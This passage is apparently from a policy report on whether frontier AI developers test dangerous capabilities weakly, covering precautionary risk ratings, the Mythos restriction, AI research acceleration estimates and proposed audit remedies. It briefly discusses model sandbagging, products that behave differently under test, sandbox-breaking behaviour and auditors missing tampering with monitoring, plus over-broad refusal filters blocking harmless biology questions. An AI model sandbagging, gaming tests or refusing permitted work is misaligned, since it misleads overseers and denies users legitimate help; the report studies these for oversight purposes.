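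OpenAI was more cautious in biology, where it counted refusals as correct answers when comparing several scores with its thresholds. This raised Astra's score on one set of 60 questions from 63% to 90%. The adjustment guards against under-elicitation caused by refusals, but not against other causes, such as a weak harness. No comparable adjustment appears among the general benchmarks.

Sol's scores in the same announcement suggest that OpenAI also had an incentive to exaggerate its models' progress at hacking. The main table gives Sol 5.5% on the test built from recent Chrome flaws, but OpenAI explains in a footnote that the benchmark's 300-turn limit held Sol back, and that it reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Astra's 39% is about seven times the lower score but only 3.4 times the higher one. As on ARC-AGI-3, giving the older model's lower score makes the new one look like a bigger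 advance, which a company would have no reason to do if it wanted to seem harmless.

These documents cover one launch by one company, with some results for its previous model. They can't show how Anthropic or Google divide their effort, and they omit staff time.

### Possible reasons for unequal effort

Developers sell coding assistants, so they have better harnesses for coding than for most hazards. That might explain weak tests in biology, but not the limits on Astra's AI research tests, which consist largely of coding. OpenAI was also able to use Codex in its expert hacking tests.

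It is reasonable to keep details about biological weapons or unfixed security flaws secret. But the biggest gaps in the table concern ordinary coding benchmarks, where publishing the number of attempts wouldn't help an attacker. The need for secrecy also can't explain PostTrainBench Lite's shorter time limit, because the underlying tasks are public tests of mathematics and coding.

Short test periods are harder to rule out because OpenAI doesn't state how long its teams had. But all 12 PostTrainBench Lite tasks could run at once, so restoring the full time limit would delay each round by only five hours. However, the teams may have had to run many rounds or been short of GPUs.

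OpenAI introduced the AI research tests for Sol's launch, and may also have kept them unchanged so that it could compare Astra with Sol. AISI keeps an old token cap for a similar reason. This explanation fits the table well, but settings chosen for comparing models are a poor basis for ruling out a capability.

The table doesn't rule out that OpenAI wanted to keep Astra below the High threshold for self-improvement. That motive was probably weak, because Astra's Critical rating for hacking had already brought OpenAI's strictest security rules into force, so a High rating for self-improvement would have added less than it would for a model with no other dangerous rating.

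## When developers rated their own models as dangerous

Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have repeatedly rated their models as dangerous, or treated them as if they were, often before they had proof. A developer that wanted only to make its models look harmless would avoid doing this. The table lists the main cases up to November 2026. It also includes Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic did not place above any new threshold, because its rating for AI research is relevant later in this report.

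| Date | Model and hazard | Developer's verdict | Main stated evidence | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, weapons of mass destruction | Stronger safeguards as a precaution; threshold not confirmed | The pace of recent progress | Filters on weapons requests and tighter security against theft |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, biology | High, as a precaution | Small gains over models already close to the threshold | Refusals, and expert review of suspicious requests |
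| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, hacking | High, as a precaution | Passed all three of OpenAI's hacking tests | Monitoring, and identity checks for heavy users |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, hacking | Too risky for general release; no formal threshold | Thousands of serious flaws found in real software | Access for just over 50 organisations |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, hacking | Critical, without the precautionary wording | Exploit tests and expert trials | Strictest security rules, wider monitoring, delayed research |
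| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, AI research | Below the threshold | Progress at least 1.5 times as fast as before | No new obligations |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's future models, AI research | Threshold met on expected progress | Internal estimates of further acceleration | A promised report and new safety measures |

### Ratings before proof

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company built stronger safeguards before any model needed them because it expected a future model to cross the threshold. It then launched Opus 4 with those safeguards while unsure whether the model required them. Anthropic listed more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which would slow down anyone trying to copy a model. It expected the filters to add "moderate" computing costs and block some harmless questions. It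 also reserved the right to remove the protections if later tests showed the model didn't need them. The protections stayed in place, and by September 2026 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 stated that the model could help someone with basic training make a known weapon.

Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk* that in June 2025 OpenAI's head of safety systems said he expected some of o3's successors to reach a High rating in biology. A month later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for the user. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in biology.

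The agent's scores on the usual tests gave little reason for this rating. OpenAI found that it did no better than earlier models on questions about virology experiments. It also scored below the median expert at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, as did o3 after OpenAI removed more contamination from the test. SecureBio's results were more worrying. The agent correctly answered four of ten questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought the agent could greatly help people who already had laboratory experience, though its mistakes could also set a semi-experienced attacker back by months.

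OpenAI could have defended a lower rating with these results. On two of SecureBio's other tests, the agent did worse than o3, apparently because its functions had changed and it was answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. Instead, OpenAI argued that many small improvements could add up to a dangerous one. Fortune (2025) quoted a social media post by OpenAI's Boaz Barak, who wrote that he couldn't be sure the model would help a novice, but that releasing it without thorough safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The following month, OpenAI also treated GPT-5's reasoning version as High in biology.

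GPT-5.3-Codex was another close decision. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three hacking tests, which OpenAI considered necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. It succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with eight for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. The two models solved about the same number of capture-the-flag challenges. On a test of consistency, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%, only slightly above the 87% with which its predecessor had apparently failed. OpenAI ran that test three times on each of 34 challenges, so the difference was about three of 102 runs.

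A company determined to stay below the threshold could also have cited Irregular's results for the same model. GPT-5.3-Codex scored no higher than the older GPT-5.2 reasoning model in any of Irregular's three categories, and it solved none of the harder multi-stage scenarios. The comparison is imperfect because Irregular used different harnesses for the two models.

But a precautionary rating also has advantages for the developer. In *Risky Business*, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI's rating of ChatGPT agent as an example for the industry. The forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused Anthropic of changing an earlier commitment around the launch of Opus 4, but one reader wondered whether Anthropic had technically kept the commitment, since the company had never confirmed that Opus 4 crossed the threshold.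 Outsiders also can't easily check whether a developer has met the requirements that come with a rating. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of OpenAI's safeguards, criticizes OpenAI for not saying whether it had the security its High level requires, and adds that outsiders would find such a claim nearly impossible to disprove.

### Was the Mythos restriction marketing?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it didn't plan to release it generally. Anthropic said the model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it needed better safeguards before selling such a model widely. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, that would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. More than 40 other organisations also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100m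 in usage credits and $4m in donations to open-source security groups.

The announcement was superb publicity, whatever Anthropic's motives. It put Anthropic's name beside some of the world's largest companies, and in it Anthropic claimed that the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and browser. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the model's 244-page model card was also the first Anthropic had published for a model it wasn't selling commercially. The restriction was short, since Anthropic released a public version, Fable 5, less than three months later at double the price of its Opus models (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

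XBOW, the security company that had praised GPT-5's hacking, gave another reason to doubt the restriction. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after the Mythos announcement. In *GPT-5.5*, Waisman and de Moor (2026) wrote that it performed "at a similar level for offensive security" to Mythos and that OpenAI was right to offer it to everyone in ChatGPT and its coding product. They compared Anthropic's approach to an invitation-only mailing list that software companies used around 2000 to share security flaws in secret. They argued that the flaws leaked anyway, which left everyone outside the list less safe, and that Mythos would likewise shut out small firms and regional hospitals, which need the most help.

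XBOW's evidence for the similarity is thin. In a companion article, *GPT-5.5*, Ziegler (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 missed 10% of the known flaws in XBOW's private benchmark, compared with 18% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 40% for GPT-5. He gives no score for Mythos and calls it comparable to GPT-5.5 only "by all accounts". XBOW was also an OpenAI partner and wanted to build GPT-5.5 into its product. But AISI's results support XBOW's claim, since GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones as often as the first version of Mythos Preview, though less often than the newer checkpoint.

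Anthropic's caution could have been sincere even if the two models were equally good at hacking. Anthropic decided to restrict its model before GPT-5.5 came out, and it predicted in the announcement that other developers would soon catch up. The similarity would show that the restriction gave defenders little extra time. It could equally mean that OpenAI released its model too freely.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defended the decision. In an exchange Mowshowitz relays in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin asked what kind of company Anthropic really was. Amodei answered with a list of costly choices, including delaying Mythos and "crazy aggressive" biology filters, and added that people could find an ulterior motive for any of them. Mowshowitz agrees that the choices were costly and doesn't think they were schemes, but he suspects that in several cases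 other legitimate considerations left Anthropic little choice. For example, Anthropic may have lacked the computing power to serve a model as large as Mythos to everyone.

Anthropic could have published the same alarming results and started selling the model at once, so the publicity from the results doesn't explain why it waited. If marketing was the main reason, the delay itself would have had to earn more than about nine weeks of general sales would have. Exclusivity can make a product more desirable, so this isn't impossible, but nobody outside Anthropic has the figures to judge it.

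### What the ratings cost and earned

Besides the delay, Anthropic faced another obstacle to selling Mythos. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page shows that customers lost access for a time to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and that Anthropic restored access for some American organisations only after the US government approved.

Fable 5 had drawbacks for ordinary users too. When its filters detected a risky question about hacking or biology, a weaker model answered instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz found the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad. Customers also had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days.

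Anthropic then worked to block fewer requests. In August it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% but kept blocking work such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In November, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the newer filters are just as robust. If so, as a developer improves its safeguards, it loses less by rating its model as dangerous.

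Developers also turned the dangerous abilities into products. Anthropic sells Mythos 5.2 to vetted security teams and life scientists, and advertises that it rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws. Unvetted business customers can use it through Claude Security, which scans their code. OpenAI paired its High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex with a similar access programme for defenders, and let other logged-in users keep the model's hacking abilities by default.

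There is little evidence in the prices that customers pay extra for dangerous capabilities. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but that may be because a large model is expensive to run. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both cost $10 for input and $50 for output. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also lists the same prices for both versions, $8 for input and $40 for output. Vetted customers therefore pay the same rate as the public, although the restricted version may still attract customers who would otherwise have chosen another developer.

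Anthropic's sales page for Mythos 5.2 lists the model's protein-design score beside its hacking scores. This weakens the earlier expectation that developers would gain commercially from high hacking scores but not from high biology scores, though biology customers are paying for help with research, not weapons.

### AI research as a selling point and a hazard

The ability to speed up AI research makes a model valuable to its developer and impressive to investors, but companies' policies also treat it as a hazard. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated in the Opus 5.5 system card that same month that progress was at least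 1.5 times as fast as before. That fell short of the doubling in Anthropic's threshold.

The two claims are compatible because they are about different quantities. Suppose human labour is all that limits progress, and the 26% of work Claude leads now takes no human time. If the other 74% takes as long as before, progress speeds up by a factor of 1/0.74, or about 1.35. If AI also makes people 1.5 times as fast at the rest, the factor is about 2.03. So with Claude leading 26% of the work, the company could be well below the threshold or just above it.

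The figures also have different uses. The 26% figure gives the public an idea of how far automation has gone, and it can impress investors without obliging Anthropic to do anything. Calvin cited it as evidence against the company, so the publicity isn't always welcome. The acceleration estimate helps determine whether Anthropic's strictest commitments apply.

METR has come closest to checking the second figure. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, and published its findings on 5 November. METR estimated that benchmark scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but stressed the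 uncertainty. On the simplest reading, AI supplied 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7. In informal polls, staff using the best internal model said they thought they were about 12 times as productive, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

METR also read public and private versions of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. This is a more direct sign of an understated hazard than any of the hacking re-runs, because METR could compare what Anthropic published with what the company knew. The problem was in what Anthropic reported, though, and METR's finding doesn't show that the company under-elicited a model or establish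 why the public version understated the acceleration.

Four days after METR's report, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and placed it below the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz objects that the system card's estimate was 1.88, with a confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28, and that 32 of 100 repeat calculations gave 2 or more. The estimate therefore can't rule out a doubling. METR's Ajeya Cotra also thought the threshold already looked crossed.

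The next day, by Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic updated the document for its planned share sale to say that it had met the threshold after all. It based this on the acceleration it expected from future models, which the policy counts along with acceleration it has observed. Ten weeks earlier, the Mythos 5.1 system card had called the acceleration "in line with current trends". Anthropic did declare itself over the threshold that could burden it most, but only after an outside investigation, and in a document that could make it legally liable if it misled investors.

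Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic may have deliberately weakened Mythos 5.2 to keep it below a factor of 2, because METR had tested an earlier version that was better at AI research. That remains speculation. Companies change models before release for many reasons, and there would have been no point in weakening the model to stay under the threshold if Anthropic was going to announce a day later that the threshold had been met.

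Outsiders can check very little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. METR takes no payment for such work, though companies give it access and free use of their models.

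METR (2026) originally concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the risk report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey.

OpenAI's claims are consistent in a similar way. In September 2026 it said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. It still rated Astra below High for self-improvement. OpenAI defines High as equivalent to a capable mid-career research engineer, so an intern would fall short of it. But OpenAI based both judgements on its own measurements, and METR's investigation covered only Anthropic.

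OpenAI introduced GPT-5.3-Codex as the most capable coding agent to date, then ruled out a High rating for self-improvement partly because the model did slightly worse than its predecessor at diagnosing problems from OpenAI's own research. That test has only 20 problems and allows one attempt at each. OpenAI's two claims about the model can both be true, since a model can get better at writing code without getting better at finding the cause of a failed experiment.

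### Do cheap safeguards or sales decide the rating?

The early ratings came when safeguards were ready. Anthropic had prepared its protections before Opus 4, and OpenAI had announced its plans for biology a month before ChatGPT agent and worked for months on its hacking safeguards. This timing could mean that companies declare a danger once doing so would do little harm to their business, or that they saw the danger coming and prepared for it, as a responsible company would.

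Astra is the clearest exception to the idea that companies declare high ratings only when doing so burdens them little, since its rating brought delays and expensive monitoring. It is still consistent with the idea that sales encourage high ratings, because hacking ability also sells. The AI research threshold fits both ideas better. It carries the heaviest potential burden, Anthropic declared it last, and OpenAI still places Astra below its High level for AI research. Yet Anthropic's published estimates had been rising towards 2 for weeks, so the late declaration may simply reflect late evidence. Even if the order of the three hazards were random, the most burdensome would come last a third of the time.

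Developers have also continued to report that their models fall short of some higher thresholds, even as scores rose. In Anthropic's test of help with novel biology, graders estimated that experts without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the work done with Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. He asks what result would have crossed it, and the same question applies to Anthropic's higher level for hacking.

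The list of high ratings can't show how developers' incentives affect their ratings. All the ratings come from two companies, and over the same 18 months models became more dangerous, safeguards became cheaper and the market for hacking ability grew. The list also includes only dangers that developers declared, so it would omit a model whose developer tested it weakly and rated it safe.

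## How outsiders can correct for weak hazard testing

When a developer rates a model as safe, most outsiders can judge that rating only from the system card. They can't repeat the tests, and they rarely learn why a score was low. They can still work out how much a low score should reassure them, and governments can change who does the testing and who pays for it.

### When a low score is reassuring

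*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes the conditions under which a test puts an upper limit on the harm a model could do. The tester picks a measure of harm, builds a safer task that resembles it, gets the best possible performance on that task, and extrapolates from the result to the real harm. Under-elicitation makes the measured performance too low, and the extrapolation carries that error into the estimate of real harm.

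Testing for misuse by people requires a red team, a group that plays the attackers, and this team must be at least as capable as the people it represents. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber the lone terrorists they represent and be more skilled. Outsiders can judge fairly easily whether a red team is capable enough if the developer discloses how many people worked on the test, for how long and with what experience. OpenAI's documents for Astra omit staff time.

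The ceiling also holds only while the model and its surroundings stay the same. People keep inventing better harnesses and training methods, so a model can become more dangerous after its release. A developer that keeps the model on its own secure servers can repeat the tests as methods improve and tighten its safeguards if the scores rise. The same low score is less reassuring for an open-weight model, because its developer can repeat the tests but can't take back the published weights, and no red team can match the whole research community that will work on the model.

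Finally, the tested version must show its full ability. Ordinary reluctance shows up across many tasks, so developers can train it out to make a helpful-only version. That version may still do badly if it copies how a person would work when another method would suit it better. Redwood Research notes that AI agents on RE-Bench checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did. Training such an agent on human examples might therefore make it worse. Fine-tuning on the dangerous task usually draws out more ability, but good examples are expensive, and a handful may not be enough. The essay calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question". Outsiders can also look for signs of sandbagging, such as results that don't fit a model's other abilities, but no such check is conclusive.

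*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators make developers publish the assumptions behind their tests and defend them to outside experts. A developer would have to argue that it had considered every important route to harm, that a model that fails the test task would also fail the real one, and that its elicitation was adequate. Barnett and Thiergart think a developer might be able to defend its elicitation when the risk is misuse by people, but they don't see how anyone could currently do so when the risk is a model acting on its own, because the tester then has to get close to the model's true limit.

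One proposal would require developers to list and justify their assumptions, and to stop development wherever the justification is inadequate. Its proponents think developers can't yet justify many of these assumptions, so the rule would probably halt a lot of frontier development at once, and few governments would adopt it in that form. A government could require the list without the automatic halt, which would at least give outsiders something specific to dispute.

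### Five questions about a published score

A reader without access to the model can ask:

- How many attempts did the model get at each task, and did one success count as a pass? A single attempt understates the danger if an attacker can cheaply try again.
- What tools and harness did the model have? An attacker would let a hacking model run code and read the results, so a score obtained without these is too low.
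- Did the tester remove refusals, and did it train the model on the task? Training matters most for open-weight models and for those that someone might steal.
- Which checkpoint did the developer test? The finished model may be able to do more.
- Was the score still rising when the budget ran out? A reader can tell only if the developer gives scores for at least two budgets.

Reed and colleagues found no full account of elicitation in any of the three reports they graded, so an incomplete account is normal and doesn't show that a test was weak. But a reader has no reason to give a developer credit for effort it didn't describe.

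High scores from outsiders also need careful interpretation. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that hacking ability is a property of the model, the harness and the test procedure together, so a tester with an elaborate harness may attribute to the model ability that comes from the harness.

### How large a safety margin to leave

A developer can allow for imperfect elicitation by treating a model as dangerous before its measured capabilities reach the threshold. Redwood Research accepts some remaining underperformance in tests if a safety margin covers it. The hard part is deciding how large the margin should be.

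Outsiders can't reliably correct for weak testing with a standard multiplier, such as assuming that a model's real ability is twice its measured score. The Naptime harness raised one single-attempt score about 35-fold and lowered another, so no single multiplier would suit both. Multipliers also fail at high scores, since doubling 60% gives 120%.

A margin is easier to defend if it is based on how the score responds to effort. In AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model scores 30% with 2.5 million tokens, 36% with 5 million and 42% with 10 million, where the developer stops, eight points below the threshold of 50%. If a likely attacker can afford 40 million tokens, two more doublings at six points each would bring the score to 54%. The developer therefore needs a margin of more than 12 points.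 If each doubling added only one point, a margin of just over two points would be enough.

This margin accounts only for a larger budget. A better harness or further training could also raise the score, and the developer would have to test those separately. Extrapolation can also overestimate the score, because gains from a larger budget tend to shrink as the score approaches 100%.

A safety margin must also cover any growth in capabilities before the next test. Barnett and Thiergart point out that developers rely on warning signs appearing well before the dangerous ability does, and that nobody can currently predict how long that gap will be or whether there will be one. Anthropic's old sixfold margin allowed for growth between tests, but not for a test that was weak to begin with.

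### What a "below" verdict is worth

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Before seeing any results, an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is above a capability threshold. Strong testing produces a "below" result for 20% of models above the threshold and 95% of models below it. Weak testing produces that result for 70% and 98%, respectively. The table applies these rates to 1,000 models, of which 300 are above the threshold.

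| | Strong testing | Weak testing |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models reported "below" | 60 of 300 | 210 of 300 |
| Safe models reported "below" | 665 of 700 | 686 of 700 |
| Chance that a model reported "below" is really above | 60 of 725, or 8% | 210 of 896, or 23% |
| Chance that a model reported "above" is really above | 240 of 275, or 87% | 90 of 104, or 87% |

A "below" verdict cuts the outsider's estimate from 30% to 8% if the testing was strong, but only to 23% if it was weak. An "above" verdict is equally convincing in both cases, because in this example weak testing misses dangerous models but rarely raises false alarms. A developer that wanted alarming results for publicity might raise them more often.

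The outsider often won't know which kind of testing the developer did. If both kinds seem equally likely, a "below" verdict leaves a 17% chance that the model is above the threshold. The verdict also raises the chance that the testing was weak from 50% to 55%, since weak testing produces that verdict more often.

The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. If the outsider starts at 5%, strong testing leaves 1% and weak testing 4%, and the difference may not matter much. If he starts at 60%, perhaps because the previous model came close to the threshold, strong testing leaves 24% and weak testing 52%.

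If an outside team then runs a second, stronger test and also reports "below", the 23% left by weak testing falls to about 6%. This assumes that the two tests miss dangerous models for unrelated reasons. If the outside team borrows the developer's harness, its test may have the same fault, and the result may add almost no information.

For this calculation, outsiders need to estimate how often the developer's tests miss dangerous models, but they don't need to judge the developer's motive. Nobody has measured that rate for any AI developer. In another industry, though, researchers have measured how often auditors are wrong and found a way to make them more accurate.

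### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year experiment they ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories likely to pollute heavily had been required to hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. The rules looked strict, since auditors had to be recertified every two years, could check the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

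But the factories still chose and paid the auditors. An auditor with a reputation for leniency could expect more business, and one who skipped the measurements could charge less. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, although a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings they reported.

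The experiment covered 473 factories. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of a proper audit and left a small profit.
3. They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the readings, without warning the factory and usually within a couple of weeks.
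4. In the second year, they paid accurate auditors more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just under the limit, where the regulator was less likely to notice them than implausibly low ones. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to make such a false report. They also reported pollution levels 50% to 70% higher than auditors under the old system.

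The factories then cut their emissions by 28%, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network behind the experiment. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, which makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 auditing firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found the same improvement when they compared audits within the same firm, so the new system had not simply attracted more honest auditors. These firms were capable of accurate work and did it when they had an incentive to.

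The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that the changes depend on each other. If factories can still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even with repeat checks. Without repeat checks, a well-paid auditor can take a bribe as well as the fee. And a randomly assigned auditor still has to skip measurements if the fee doesn't cover them. The researchers did find some evidence outside the experimental comparison that paying for accuracy helped on its own.

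Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. Software now selects the auditor, and according to J-PAL, the factory pays a fixed price. So inspected companies can pay for the system without corrupting it, as long as they control neither the choice of auditor nor the price.

### How far the lesson applies to AI

An AI developer that hires a tester has much the same reasons to prefer a lenient and cheap one as a company that hires a pollution auditor. A tester who gives a model one attempt when an attacker would make ten is like an auditor who skips half the pollution samples. Bova and colleagues' scheme for paying regulators also needs an independent way to discover missed hazards, which repeat checks could provide.

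Random repeat checks would also show how common bad testing is, which selectively published re-runs can't. Suppose developers badly under-elicited their models in 10 of 100 evaluations. If a regulator picked 20 at random and had a strong team repeat them, it would find two bad ones on average. The estimate would be rough, since the regulator would have about a 10% chance of finding none, but it wouldn't be systematically too high or too low.

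The biggest difference is that elicitation has no standard procedure. Gujarat's auditors and the engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same outlets with the same standard procedures, so a large and persistent gap between their readings was good evidence of false reporting. In elicitation, a second tester might get a higher score because it thought of a better harness, and a regulator that cut the first tester's pay for this would punish an honest team for bad luck or for going first. A regulator could lessen the problem by fixing the budget and number of attempts in advance and checking whether the tester had followed them, but testers might then do only the required minimum.

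The AI industry is also much smaller. Gujarat's experiment drew on 42 auditing firms in its first year. With only a few frontier developers and a few teams able to test them, random assignment would keep matching the same parties, and a tester that displeased a developer could still expect to work with it again. Random assignment would also give secret or dangerous models to testers that the developer hadn't vetted.

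Factories cut their emissions partly because the regulator could fine or close them. An accurate audit of an AI model will have less effect if the developer has promised little about what it will do when the model crosses a capability threshold.

A product can also behave differently during a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. According to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, software in about 482,000 cars sold in the United States recognised the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during that test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Regulators began investigating after researchers at West Virginia University and a non-profit raised questions about the cars' emissions, and Volkswagen admitted the cheating when the regulators demanded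 an explanation. Repeating the official test would not have exposed the cheating. Auditors of AI models likewise need tests that the developer hasn't seen, as well as repeats of the developer's own.

### Equal effort and better access

The most direct remedy would be to require developers to put at least as much effort into testing for hazards as they put into testing general ability. A developer that reported its best result from several harnesses on a coding benchmark would have to try as many on its hacking and biology tests, with similar budgets and staff time.

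The computing would cost little. At AISI's average price, attempting every task in its hacking suite 26 times would cost less than one of ARC Prize's runs of Astra on puzzle games. Skilled staff would cost more, particularly in biology, where developers can't reuse the harnesses they build for their coding products. The security risk is modest because the work stays inside the company, though the developer would have to protect any version it had trained to be more dangerous.

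Under this rule, a developer would keep the records of its own effort, so it could still distort them. It could also comply by testing everything badly. A better rule would require hazard testing to match the effort the developer puts into general benchmarks or the effort a likely attacker would make, whichever is greater.

Outside testers could provide an independent check if they had "helpful-only" versions of the model, which don't refuse requests. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats such access as necessary for estimating the worst a model could do. Some testers already get it, on terms the developer sets. Sharing a helpful-only version takes little extra work if the developer has already made one for its own tests, although its engineers have to support the outside testers.

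Security is a more serious obstacle. Every organisation that holds an account for a non-refusing model is another target for thieves, and testing can go wrong even without an intruder, as AISI's incident in July 2026 showed. Developers could require testers to work on company premises or on monitored machines. Secure enclaves might eventually satisfy both sides. These are protected hardware that hides the model from the tester and the test from the developer. Anthropic and AISI have tried this with PySyft software, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

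Testers who rely on a developer for access also have an incentive to stay on good terms with it. A law that guaranteed qualified testers access would make them less dependent on the developer, because it could no longer withdraw access after an unwelcome finding.

### Bounties for higher scores

Petrov and Volkov suggested elicitation bounties after their hacking competitions at Palisade. A sponsor would publish a model's score on a set of tasks and pay anyone who could raise it. Bounties are useful when nobody knows beforehand which harness will work, because many teams can try different ideas and the sponsor pays only for success. Palisade attracted entrants with a few thousand dollars, but harder tasks would need larger prizes, and somebody would have to pay for the computing used by teams that fail.

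Bounties would be safest for testing a model's hacking ability, because teams can attack practice systems. In biology, an open competition would reward people for finding the best way to extract dangerous knowledge from a model, and some might publish or sell what they found. A sponsor could limit entry to vetted teams, but would lose much of the benefit of asking a crowd.

Bounty entrants earn money only by raising the model's score on a hazard test, while the developer benefits from a low score. Entrants therefore have reason to exploit faults in the grading or to repeat runs until one scores well by chance. The sponsor could guard against this by paying only for improvements that carry over to new tasks. Someone other than the developer should also choose the tasks, since otherwise the developer could offer bounties only where it expected little improvement.

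### Four levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes that outsiders examine whole companies instead of single models. An accurate audit of a model's public version can still miss a more dangerous internal version, or become outdated when the developer adds a tool. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust, and gives only rough cost estimates.

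| Level | Length and cost | What auditors could find | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps between policy and documents | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months; about $1m or more | Careless testing; favourable results picked from a larger set | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
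| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Active deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Only level 1 was possible when the paper was published, and the paper projected that level 2 would become possible by mid-2026 and level 3 in early 2027 at the earliest.

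According to the paper, a level 1 audit could miss abilities that need sophisticated elicitation, so it would do little about under-elicitation. At level 2, auditors would repeat some of the developer's tests to confirm that it ran them as described. This would expose a developer that had hidden its higher scores. But an auditor who repeats a weak test will get the same low score, and could confirm that the developer reported the test accurately even though the result is misleading. Level 2 auditors would also do extensive testing of their own with the safeguards off, which is more useful. A government that adopted these levels would therefore need to make sure that auditors spent enough of their time on their own tests.

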